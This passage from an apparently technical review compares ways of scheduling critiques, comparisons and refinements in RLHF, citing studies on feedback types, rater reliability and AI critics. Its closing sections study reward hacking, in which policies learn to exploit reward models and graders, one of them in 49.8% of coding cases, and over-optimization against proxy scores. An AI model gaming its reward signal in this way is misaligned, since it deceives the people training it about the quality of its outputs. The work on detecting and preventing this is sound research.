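Six researchers in language processing also compared answers to 300 of the test prompts. With PPO, they preferred DAIF to comparisons alone in 33.8% of cases, preferred comparisons alone in 17.9% and called the rest ties. With DPO, they preferred DAIF in 51.4% and comparisons alone in 19.1%. They preferred DAIF's answers to the datasets' reference answers about three quarters of the time. They didn't compare DAIF with random assignment or with a different match between perplexity groups and feedback types, so their judgments don't show whether sorting by perplexity caused DAIF's lead.

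### DAIF's reward model and over-optimization

Yu and colleagues think DAIF worked mainly because it reduced over-optimization, their term for reward hacking during PPO. They compared the policy's scores from the reward model used to train it with its scores from the OpenAssist reward model. In the DAIF run, both scores rose together until the OpenAssist score levelled off while the training score kept rising. Over-optimization began earlier in the other runs, so a reward model trained on matched feedback seems to have remained useful for longer. But the test uses the OpenAssist score as a proxy for real quality, so it would not detect a policy that exploited errors common to both reward models.

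The accuracy of the reward models is harder to interpret. On 2,700 held-out pairs covering all three types of feedback, DAIF's reward model picked the better answer 88.5% of the time. Accuracy was 86.5% for the model trained on critiques, 83.2% for refinements, 80.8% for the random mixture, 78.0% for all three types and 73.5% for comparisons. The three single types ranked in the opposite order on policy score, with comparisons best and critiques worst.

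This may be because most of the test pairs contain an original answer and a revised version of it. A reward model trained on such pairs can do well by recognising revisions, for instance because they are longer or more detailed. That wouldn't help it choose between two ordinary answers from the policy. A team that compares feedback types should therefore test all its reward models on pairs of ordinary answers labelled by people.

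### Testing the match between groups and types

There are six ways to assign three types of feedback to three groups, and Yu and colleagues tried them all:

| Lowest perplexity | Middle | Highest perplexity | OpenAssist, PPO | OpenAssist, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Refinement | Comparison | 0.836 | 1.010 |
| Comparison | Critique | Refinement | 0.804 | 0.890 |
| Critique | Comparison | Refinement | 0.765 | 0.858 |
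| Refinement | Critique | Comparison | 0.659 | 0.787 |
| Comparison | Refinement | Critique | 0.639 | 0.665 |
| Refinement | Comparison | Critique | 0.627 | 0.704 |

DAIF's arrangement won, but the runner-up used comparisons on the prompts with the lowest perplexity, where DAIF uses critiques. Each type appears in each group twice, and averaging those two PPO scores shows which placements mattered:

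| Type | Lowest perplexity | Middle | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Refinement | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Comparison | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Critiques worked best on prompts with low perplexity and badly on those with high perplexity. The placement of comparisons made little difference. Each average comes from only two runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Still, the results support the rule's claim about critiques better than its claim about comparisons.

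The pattern for critiques may reflect the policy's ability to use advice. In DAIF, the small policy has to carry out a critique's suggestions itself, while GPT-3.5 writes the refinements. The paper includes one example from each perplexity group. On a low-perplexity question about the War of 1812, OpenAssist scored the policy's revision at 0.68 and GPT-3.5's rewrite at 0.52. The rewrite scored higher on a medium-perplexity question about feelings of inferiority, 2.72 to 1.75, and also on the high-perplexity example. If this explanation is right, critiques should become usable on more prompts as the policy improves, which is a reason to keep collecting them late in training. The explanation wouldn't apply to a reward model that reads critiques directly.

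Perplexity also separated the tasks almost as much as the individual prompts:

| Task | Prompts with critiques | Prompts with refinements | Prompts with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 6,225 | 3,076 | 693 |
| Questions | 3,763 | 6,128 | 109 |
| Summaries | 12 | 790 | 9,198 |

Two further runs suggest that both the task and the perplexity within each task matter. One ignored perplexity and used critiques for all dialogue, refinements for all questions and comparisons for all summaries. It scored 0.775 with PPO and 0.872 with DPO, achieving a little over half of DAIF's lead over random assignment. The other split each task's items into thirds by perplexity and scored 0.754 and 0.847, achieving about two fifths of the lead.

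A team could find the best feedback type for each task by running a small pilot with each type on each kind of prompt, without measuring perplexity. With DPO, dialogue scored highest after training on critiques alone, questions after refinements alone and summaries after comparisons alone. Those three scores average 0.859, close to the 0.872 of the run that assigned types by task.

With PPO, more than four fifths of DAIF's advantage over comparisons alone came from summaries, where it scored 0.891 against 0.630. The two were level on dialogue. Feedback on summaries is unlikely to explain the gap, because 92% of the summary prompts received comparisons in both runs. The critiques and refinements on the other tasks may have improved the reward model in ways that carried over to summaries, or the two runs may have differed by chance. With DPO, DAIF's lead was spread fairly evenly over the tasks.

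### The calculation behind the rule

Yu and colleagues chose the match between groups and types by a measure they call information gain. They collected all three types of feedback on 500 other prompts and calculated, for each resulting pair of answers,

$$H(p) - H(p^*), \qquad p = \frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi(a^+) + \pi(a^-)}, \qquad \pi^*(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, a⁺ the better answer, a⁻ the worse one, π the untrained policy and R the OpenAssist score. The second policy, π*, is the one that ideal training on OpenAssist's scores would produce, and p* is the same fraction as p calculated with π*. The measure is large when the untrained policy is undecided between the two answers and the ideal policy is not.

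Unlike expected information gain, this measure uses only one reward function, which the team knows in advance. The difference between the two entropies can be negative. Suppose the untrained policy favours the worse answer by nine to one, and OpenAssist's scores would bring the odds to even. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to one bit, so the pair gets a "gain" of −0.53 bits, although it would correct a clear mistake. The measure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a team would learn from a rater's answer.

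OpenAssist both helped to choose the rule and scored the results, which gives DAIF an advantage over the alternatives. DAIF also did better than comparisons alone in GPT-4's ratings and the human judgments, but only OpenAssist scored the six arrangements and the different ways of grouping prompts. When Yu and colleagues grouped prompts by OpenAssist's score instead of perplexity, with the worst answers receiving comparisons, the result was 0.769 with PPO and 0.972 with DPO. The DPO result is close enough to DAIF's 1.010 that perplexity may have no special role.

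Anyone reproducing the method should also check the published code, because the paper's perplexity formula lacks a minus sign in its exponent. As printed, it gives the highest values to the most confident answers, which would reverse the groups.

### Why DAIF is not a schedule

Yu and colleagues collected all their feedback in one round, on answers from the untrained policy. They observe that sampled answers to easier prompts tend to be similar and that differences in quality emerge on harder ones. In their three examples, the OpenAssist scores of the policy's first answer and its alternative differed by 0.56 points at low perplexity, 1.08 at medium and 1.62 at high. Three chosen examples are weak evidence, but a policy would be expected to give similar answers when it is confident. These findings suggest that low-perplexity prompts are unlike the early stage of training, when good and bad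 outputs are easy to tell apart. A team would have to assume the two are alike to use the rule over time.

DAIF therefore requests comparisons when one answer is more likely to be clearly better, and critiques when the answers are similar. The proposal to start with critiques does the reverse, since it uses critiques while outputs are easy to tell apart and saves comparisons for later.

Applying DAIF's rule in every round wouldn't produce a critiques-first schedule either. With fixed perplexity thresholds, a policy that grew more deterministic would receive more and more critiques as training went on. If the team divided the prompts into new thirds each round, the shares would stay the same. Yu and colleagues varied the shares within their single round and found that roughly equal thirds came closest to the best result.

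### Choosing the type at every query

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, let the algorithm choose both the type of feedback and the particular query each time. Their robot can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a verdict of good or bad, which is the barest form of critique. Before each request, the algorithm:

1. takes a sample of reward functions that fit the answers so far;
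2. generates random behaviours that the robot could perform from its current position;
3. calculates, for each type, how likely every possible answer is under each reward function;
4. finds the query of each type with the greatest expected information gain;
5. divides that gain by the logarithm of the type's cost and asks the query with the highest result.

The method can compare such different types of feedback because it translates every answer into behaviours the person accepts and behaviours they reject. In a comparison, the person accepts the winner and rejects the loser, and in a correction, they accept the new behaviour and reject the original. In a demonstration, they accept one behaviour over all the others, while by saying "bad" they reject only the behaviour shown. A critique in words would need a similar translation, but there is no ready list of the notices that a remark such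 as "too cheerful for bad news" rules out.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems. When all types cost the same, the choices were:

| Problem | First choice | Later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating eight hidden numbers | Corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries | Comparisons |
| Controlling a simple dynamical system | One demonstration | Comparisons |
| Landing a spacecraft | One demonstration | Comparisons, with an occasional demonstration |
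| Placing toppings on a pizza | One demonstration | Comparisons |

In every case, the algorithm moved from richer feedback to comparisons, and it never chose the good-or-bad verdict. The long run of corrections is weak evidence for an extended critique phase because it occurred in the most artificial problem. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) explains that each "behaviour" in that problem is a list of eight numbers, rewarded according to how closely it points in the same direction as a hidden list. The researchers disabled demonstrations because a single one would almost have given away the answer. In the other three problems, the adaptive rule arrived at DemPref's order and switched after only one demonstration.

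Adding costs disrupted this order. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a verdict at 5, and the algorithm then asked for many more verdicts. The timing of these low-cost critiques depended on the problem, even though the costs were identical. They came at the start in the dynamical system, midway through in the number-estimation task, and at scattered points in the spacecraft-landing task.

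The logarithm makes those choices difficult to interpret. A demonstration takes four times as long as a verdict, but dividing by the logarithm of the time means that it needs only 1.86 times as much information to be chosen. If the team measured time in seconds instead of minutes, a demonstration would need only 1.24 times as much. A switching rule shouldn't depend on the unit, so dividing by the time itself is safer.

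INQUIRE learned better on average than DemPref or any single type of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting position, where a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first. However, the version of DemPref tested here collected three demonstrations and then chose comparisons by volume removal, the flawed alternative to information gain, so part of INQUIRE's advantage may have come from better comparisons rather than better timing.

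The simulated teacher also never made a mistake. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that errors affect types of feedback differently. A clumsy demonstration still shows roughly what the person wants, while a wrong verdict indicates the opposite. They used the same reliability setting for every type and suggest giving each its own. A team would have to estimate these settings from repeated judgments by its raters.

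### Adaptive choice with people

Callaghan tested the approach further in simulation and then with people, varying how the robot represented the reward. One version learned only how important each feature was (for example, the spread of toppings on a pizza), while another also learned each feature's target value. In the pizza task, the first version mostly asked for demonstrations throughout, while the second started with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons. The time to switch therefore depended on the reward model's design as well as the task, and a team that changed its reward model halfway through a run would have to reconsider its schedule.

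Choosing the most informative type of feedback each time didn't guarantee the best final result. Callaghan paired three versions of the robot with three simulated teachers on a pizza task with six features. Adaptive choice ended with a higher reward than demonstrations alone in one of the nine pairings, matched them in two and did worse in six. Good-or-bad verdicts were the worst single type in seven of the nine. The experiment ignored cost, which makes demonstrations look better, but it also shows that choosing by informativeness can mean abandoning a good type of feedback too soon.

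Eleven people then taught simulated agents both the pizza and the landing tasks, with ten queries for each. In the landing task, the version that learned only the importance of features at first mostly asked for corrections and improved quickly, but it grew worse as it switched to comparisons. Callaghan suggests that people's answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from. However, the agents also had to choose from 2,200 landings computed in advance. When he repeated the simulations with that restriction, performance fell in a similar way, so people's answers may not have been the cause.

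Either way, the rule kept selecting comparisons while performance fell. It calculates how informative an answer should be but doesn't check how informative earlier answers were. A team could add this check by holding out some judgments from each batch and testing whether the reward model predicts them better after a switch than before. If it doesn't, the team can switch back.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that learns which behaviours are unsafe and chooses its queries in two steps. It first selects critical situations to ask about, then uses information gain to choose the form of feedback for them. INQUIRE, by contrast, has to ask from whatever situation the robot is in, which Fitzgerald and colleagues list as a limitation.

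The second step weighs the effort each form takes and the chance that a person will respond in it. That chance could matter a great deal for written critiques. If a critique would provide two bits of information but raters leave the box empty half the time, each request provides one bit on average. Anand and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method learned to avoid undesirable behaviour from relatively little feedback. In a user study with a physical robot, they report that it obtained informative feedback that sped up learning. Both results support choosing the form to suit the situation, but they don't establish that any form belongs early or late.

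### When questions come first and corrections later

An assistant learning one user's preferences has reasons to follow the opposite order. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a written memory of each user's preferences and two ways to update it. If a request is ambiguous and the memory doesn't help, the agent asks a question before acting. If it acts wrongly, the user corrects it afterwards.

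For example, a new user asks for her favourite drink. The agent doesn't know what it is, so it asks, and she says Coke. Months later, she has switched to coffee. The agent's memory still contains a clear answer, so the agent brings Coke again without asking and learns of the error only when she corrects it.

Liang and colleagues prove that the two channels complement each other. In their model, the expected number of mistakes over T tasks grows no faster than

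$$K + \gamma\, T\, m^{-k}$$

apart from constant factors. K is the number of times the user's preferences change, γ the share of ambiguous tasks, m the number of options in each question and k the number of questions the agent may ask. With 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, three changes of preference and two questions of four options each, this gives 3 + 200/16, or about 16. Without questions, mistakes grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous tasks. Without corrections, a change of preference can leave the agent wrong on a constant share of all tasks. The result assumes that one correction is enough to put the memory right, which a vague complaint wouldn't be.

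On benchmarks for household manipulation and online shopping, the agent made fewer initial errors and adapted faster to changed preferences than agents that had no memory or only one of the two channels.

The experiment doesn't test RLHF, because the agent writes to a memory instead of retraining a reward model, but the problem it addresses can also arise in RLHF. Suppose a property company decides halfway through training that every notice must include an emergency phone number. The members of the reward model's ensemble all learned from earlier judgments, so they would probably still agree about notices without a number, and a method that looks for disagreement would probably not select those notices. A rater writing critiques of a few random notices would mention the missing number at once.

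This is a reason to keep collecting some critiques of random outputs throughout training, even if most of the budget has moved to exploratory queries. It is also a reason to switch back to critiques when the team changes what it wants from the policy, regardless of separability.

### The missing test of the schedule

A direct test would take the policy through several rounds of RLHF, spend the same budget in every run and change only the times at which raters give critiques or answer exploratory queries. None of these experiments does that:

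| Method | Does the policy improve between requests? | Does the type of feedback change over time? |
|---|---|---|
| DemPref, in the test of order | No, the comparisons come from a fixed stock of random behaviours. | Yes |
| DAIF | No, all the feedback concerns the untrained policy. | No |
| INQUIRE | No, each query uses newly generated random behaviours. | Yes |

The two robot methods move to comparisons because the algorithm has learned more about the reward. The behaviours never get better, so subtler faults can't explain the move. This supports one reason for collecting rich feedback early, that it helps most when the reward model has learned almost nothing. These methods don't test the other reason, that critiques become less useful as obvious faults disappear.

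The robot results also suggest that the opening phase of a critiques-first plan can be short. INQUIRE switched after the first of 20 queries in three of its four problems. A demonstration contains far more information than a critique of a tenants' notice, so a language model would need more than one critique before the switch. But these experiments give no reason to spend half the budget on critiques before switching.

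## What raters can supply as outputs get harder to judge

Most of the switching rules described so far assume that a rater is equally reliable throughout training. But a rater may start with notices that omit the day and later read notices that are complete, polite and occasionally wrong about something she would have to look up. She will probably take longer to judge these, other raters may disagree with her more often, and she may find it harder to explain her judgments. These changes affect critiques and comparisons to different degrees.

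### How long a judgment takes

People can judge visible behaviour quickly. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, or under four seconds each on average.

Checking facts is much slower. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to verify single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, with online research where necessary. They averaged 25.2 sentences an hour, or about 143 seconds each. An hour of rater time therefore yields 900 of the quicker judgments or 25 fact checks. Neither experiment followed raters through a training run, but training tends to remove the faults that raters notice at a glance, so more of the remaining faults should take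 minutes to find.

The earliest outputs aren't always the easiest to judge, however. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) give a robot a rough reward function before it receives any human feedback. They expect this to give the robot's early movements some purpose, making them easier for people to evaluate. Judging may therefore get easier at first and harder later.

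A written critique also takes time to type. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, found that people working with ChatGPT on a piece of writing typed an average of 242 characters each time they gave feedback. At 40 words a minute, that takes about 73 seconds. Combining this with the other two figures gives a rough idea of how relative costs could change:

| Situation | Comparison | Critique of one output |
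|---|---|---|
| A glance is enough | 4 seconds | 77 seconds |
| The rater has to check one claim in each output | 286 seconds | 216 seconds |

The figures come from different tasks, so the exact ratios mean little. But they show that comparisons can stop being cheaper once checking takes longer than writing, because the rater has two outputs to check. The critiques-first schedule would switch to comparisons at about that time.

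### Mistaking guesses for missing data

If raters are guessing, an algorithm that looks for epistemic uncertainty can mistake the noise in their answers for it.

Suppose two notices differ only in whether tenants should run the cold tap for two minutes or ten when the water comes back. The raters don't know which is right, so they guess. The reward model has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, 90% of raters will choose the two-minute notice, and under the second, only 10% will. The formula for expected information gain gives 0.53 bits per answer, which makes this pair look like an excellent query.

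The first rater picks two minutes, and the probabilities move to 90% and 10%. If the second rater picks ten, the probabilities return to 50% each. The algorithm again calculates that another answer would provide 0.53 bits, and it may send the pair to a third rater. If the second rater agrees with the first, the algorithm assigns 98.8% probability to the first hypothesis. Both raters are guessing, so they agree half the time. The team has paid for two answers that either leave the probabilities unchanged or produce unjustified confidence.

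The algorithm can't detect the problem from these answers because, under both hypotheses, nine raters in ten know the right advice. AERO's filter for toss-ups wouldn't remove the pair either, because each hypothesis makes a confident prediction. A team can detect the problem by having two raters judge each pair in a sample of its exploratory pairs. Raters who are right 90% of the time will disagree on 18% of pairs, while guessers will disagree on half.

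Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that items a machine finds uncertain are also harder for people. They built an AI fact-checker, ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The human figures below are for the majority vote of several raters, and the first row follows from the published totals:

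| Sentences | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 62% | About 92% | About 82% |
| AI confidence of 62% or lower | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate on the uncertain sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell much further, so human answers were most useful there despite being noisier. Using the human vote for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The fact-checker judged single sentences and wasn't a reward model, but the result suggests that a team should keep its exploratory queries and expect extra noise in the answers.

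### Asking questions that people can answer

Some uncertain pairs are easier to judge than others, and a simulated rater may not reveal the difference. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a delivery robot choosing a route and a robot arm carrying a cup across a table. The method draws several plausible reward functions, plans the best movement for each and shows the person the most informative pair of movements. It can also change the simulated surroundings, such as by replacing grass with gravel, if that would make the difference between two preferences easier to see.

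One rival method chose pairs from random movements in random surroundings, and those movements didn't have to reach the goal. In simulation, it was competitive with CRED on the delivery task. The researchers then had 25 people answer six queries per task with each of three methods. On the delivery task, the reward learned through CRED had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, against 0.57 for the rival. People rated the ease of choosing at 6.0 out of 7 for CRED, 4.5 for the rival and 5.0 for the third method, and they reported the lowest mental workload with CRED. The simulations used more than six queries, so the two comparisons aren't exactly alike, but the ratings suggest that people found the random movements hard to interpret.

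Infomax may select two strange outputs, while CRED's pairs resemble those of double Thompson sampling. Simulated raters can answer both kinds of query, but human raters may have more trouble with the strange pairs, which is relevant to choosing between infomax and double Thompson sampling for language models.

Kompatscher and colleagues give raters more control over which clips to compare. Their interface sorts clips of a robot's behaviour into nested groups of similar clips and marks the comparisons on which three reward models disagree most. The rater can follow these suggestions or pick two groups herself and say which is better. If one group has eight clips and the other five, the system turns her verdict into eight pairs.

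Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison for 21 minutes each, teaching a simulated robot to hop forward. With groups, they produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. Robots trained with groups earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with pairs. However, groups produced the better robot in only seven of ten cases, and the researchers don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding.

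The extra preferences may not explain the improvement. In simulations that gave every method the same number of preferences, groups selected by the algorithm did worse than ordinary pairs, while groups selected by the simulated rater did best. But that simulated rater had access to the true rewards and spread its choices evenly from bad behaviour to good, more precisely than any person could. The researchers also doubt that their display would work for the huge range of outputs from a language model.

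Their reason for wanting varied comparisons is relevant to the order of feedback. Early in training, a robot mostly falls over, and the obvious lesson is that standing is better than lying down. A robot that learns only this will stand still. It also has to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still, so even an early batch needs some less obvious comparisons.

Another way to help raters is to tell them where the reward model is uncertain. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested this with a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The initial demonstrations provided little information about one feature, such as the distance to a nearby person. The researchers varied whether the robot started with this feature marked as unknown and whether they told participants to focus on it. Twelve people tried all four combinations, with ten queries for each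 of two tasks. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Telling participants what to focus on also made the queries easier and reduced the reported workload, although participants didn't significantly prefer being told.

In simulations with one unknown feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then declined. The explanations directed attention to that feature, so the answers concerned only that feature and gave no information about how to weigh it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Late comparisons between language model outputs often require weighing qualities against each other, such as clarity against completeness. A team could use explanations when a particular gap appears and then return to asking for overall judgments. However, the missing feature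 was known for certain in the user study, whereas a reward model would have to infer it.

Merker and colleagues also found little evidence that comparisons are mentally easier than richer feedback. They compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier experiment who had physically guided a robot's arm. Comparisons were far less physically demanding, but with physical effort excluded, workload scores were 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for guiding the arm. That difference was not significant, though with groups this small, a real one could have gone unnoticed.

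### When raters can't put the fault into words

Critiques can become harder to write even if raters still notice that something is wrong. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users about the feedback they give. Many found it hard to explain why an answer was unsatisfactory, and some repeated the request or gave up. One said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Others checked only an answer's overall structure because verifying every claim took too long. The researchers also cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback.

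They then built an interface with several aids. Users could attach comments to particular phrases, answer clarifying questions from the chatbot and receive suggestions for making their feedback more specific. Twenty people completed one writing task with this interface and another with ChatGPT:

| Feedback | ChatGPT | Interface with aids |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the goal of the task | 32.5% | 58.4% |
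| Says what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Is clearly expressed | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. The interface added highlighted passages to the user's message along with the comments, so part of the extra length may be copied text. Some users felt more in control but said the work took more mental effort. Users were about equally satisfied with the final text from both systems.

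The participants were ordinary users working on their own texts, and trained, paid raters might do better. Still, the aids improved the content of feedback much more reliably than its clarity. If the faults late in training are mainly ones that raters can sense but not describe, a better feedback form may not be enough to keep written critiques useful, though raters could still record their preferences by comparing outputs.

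### Critiques that help the rater judge

The strongest argument for keeping critiques late in training is that they can reveal faults raters miss. If a notice gives the wrong date for a public holiday, raters who don't spot the mistake will prefer the notice for its tone, and collecting more of their comparisons will only reinforce the error. A critique that points out the wrong date could correct their judgment. Critiques add little early in training, when raters can see most faults unaided, but they should become more valuable as the remaining faults become harder to find.

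McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of help in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), training language models called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. Late in training, one would expect a critic to be most useful on outputs like these, which have already passed human review.

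The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but invented fewer, so the person contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms.

In a harder test, Jain and colleagues asked whether an AI assistant could help people on the sentences where it was less accurate than they were. They compared ten forms of help, made up of different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Showing only the search results and quotations worked best, because it helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. When raters had this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for raters alone and 87.7% for the AI alone.

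### When the critique is wrong

Verdicts, reasoning and confidence scores made people rely on the AI too much. The accuracy figures for the 280 uncertain sentences show how costly this can be. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of them. If raters had always adopted its verdict, their accuracy would have fallen from 71.3% to 60.5%. More generally, if a rater adopts the AI's verdict with probability s, regardless of whether it is right, her accuracy changes by

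$$s \times (\text{AI accuracy} - \text{rater accuracy})$$

At s = 0.5, help on these sentences would lower her accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while the same habit would raise it by about five points on the sentences where the AI was confident. A persuasive critique thus helps if the critic is more accurate than the rater on that kind of item, or if the rater can tell good critiques from bad ones. Giving her evidence without a verdict helps her tell them apart.

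The wording of a critique can make this harder. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), which compares scientific reviews written by people with those written by language models, warns that expert-sounding language can make a critique seem more authoritative without improving the judgment behind it.

A shared critique can also make raters agree without making the output easier to judge. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny pilot in which four reviewers rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The pilot is too small to show which scores were better, but the narrower range is what one would expect if the critique had anchored the reviewers' opinions. A team that uses rater agreement to measure separability should therefore measure it before raters see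 any critique. Otherwise, the team might mistake the critique's influence for outputs becoming easier to judge.

Asking raters for an initial verdict before showing them the critique provides that measurement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this step reduced over-reliance. The step also shows how often the critique changes a rater's mind. If the team knows the right answers for some items, it can count how many of those changes were improvements.

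### Two uses of critiques and two schedules

Critiques can be used to train the reward model or the policy, or they can help a rater judge an output, in which case the rater may give only a comparison. A schedule that simply moves from critiques to comparisons does not distinguish between these uses, although one may become more valuable as the other becomes less so.

The case for using critiques as training data is strongest early in RLHF, when the reward model has few comparisons to learn from. If raters write the critiques, they may also find it harder to put later ones into words. Critiques can also help raters judge outputs. They add little while faults are obvious, but could help much more once raters begin to miss them. A model can write these critiques, so raters spend little time on them beyond reading them.

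The value of this help may not keep rising, however. Jain and colleagues found that as raters gained practice, even evidence alone stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading forms of help became harmful. The sentences in the experiment didn't come from a policy in training, so it doesn't show what happens when outputs become harder to judge while raters improve. A team that keeps the same raters for months may need less help than one that hires new raters for every batch.

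In the later rounds, a team could therefore request fewer written critiques for training and show raters more evidence about the outputs they compare. Throughout the run, it should have raters judge some items both with and without that evidence, because evidence that improved accuracy in the second month may have no effect, or reduce accuracy, by the sixth.

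## Preventing reward hacking as the mix changes

Even with reliable raters, a policy can learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Changing the mix of feedback can expose these errors or make them worse, depending on which outputs raters see and which score is used to train the policy in the meantime.

### How a rising score can hide falling quality

Suppose raters have judged notices of five to 40 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they gave the day and the hours. Reward hacking could then develop in these steps:

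1. The reward model learns that longer notices are better, which is true of nearly all its training data.
2. Policy training makes high-scoring notices more likely, so they grow to 60 words, then 100.
3. Raters have judged nothing like these notices, so their scores depend on a pattern that may no longer hold.
4. Training reinforces the notices that the reward model overrates and discourages those it underrates, so the remaining errors are mostly overestimates.
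5. The policy writes 300 words about the history of the pipes. Its score has risen throughout, but tenants can no longer find the day.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) traces reward hacking to estimating an objective from data and then optimising it adaptively. A reward model can fit every judgment collected so far and still be a poor target for training.

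Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. A reward model with six billion parameters took the place of human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score, which counted as true quality, rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed

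$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. True quality peaks when log d equals a/b − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons a reward model's score can rise more than true quality does. The first is random noise in the scores, because selecting high-scoring outputs partly selects those that the noise happened to favor. When the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in score is real, but quality still rises. Noise of this kind therefore doesn't explain a fall in quality, which they attribute mainly to the second reason, outputs outside the reward model's training data, like the 300-word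 notice.

A KL penalty limits the damage from reward hacking, but in their runs it only had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given KL distance from the starting model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar limitation in coding tasks. Without a penalty, one policy exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

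### What fresh judgments can fix

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole training loop with new judgments on the latest policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds together cover a distance d, true quality should rise by

$$b\,d \log k$$

compared with one round. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The prediction assumes that a and b stay constant from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Fresh judgments also leave the loss from random noise unchanged.

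*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, true quality, as scored by the seven-billion-parameter model, became negative once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence when each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between the smaller reward models' scores and true quality narrowed but never closed, and for most methods the gains became small after three rounds.

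Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data, so the advantage may come from quantity as much as variety. Either way, a change of feedback type is no reason to discard old judgments the team has already paid for.

Policies that restarted from the original model each round improved, while those that continued from the latest policy often failed to recover from earlier reward hacking. In the third and fourth rounds, the average true score of the continued policies never rose above zero. Better feedback may therefore not fix a policy that has already learned an exploit.

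*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* helps explain why the gains from more comparisons shrink. With a KL divergence of K, a policy can do about as well as if it picked the best of e to the power K outputs. M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, so a policy that selects from a larger pool is selecting among outputs that raters have never judged. Apart from constants, the achievable gain grows as

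$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$$

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, roughly doubles log M. By this formula, that justifies only twice the divergence and raises the gain by about 40%. The curve fitted results from experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest trained model. The theory assumes that the team chooses pairs without any information about their rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how much exploratory queries could improve on these figures. A team also can't use log M directly as its KL limit, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than picking the best of several samples.

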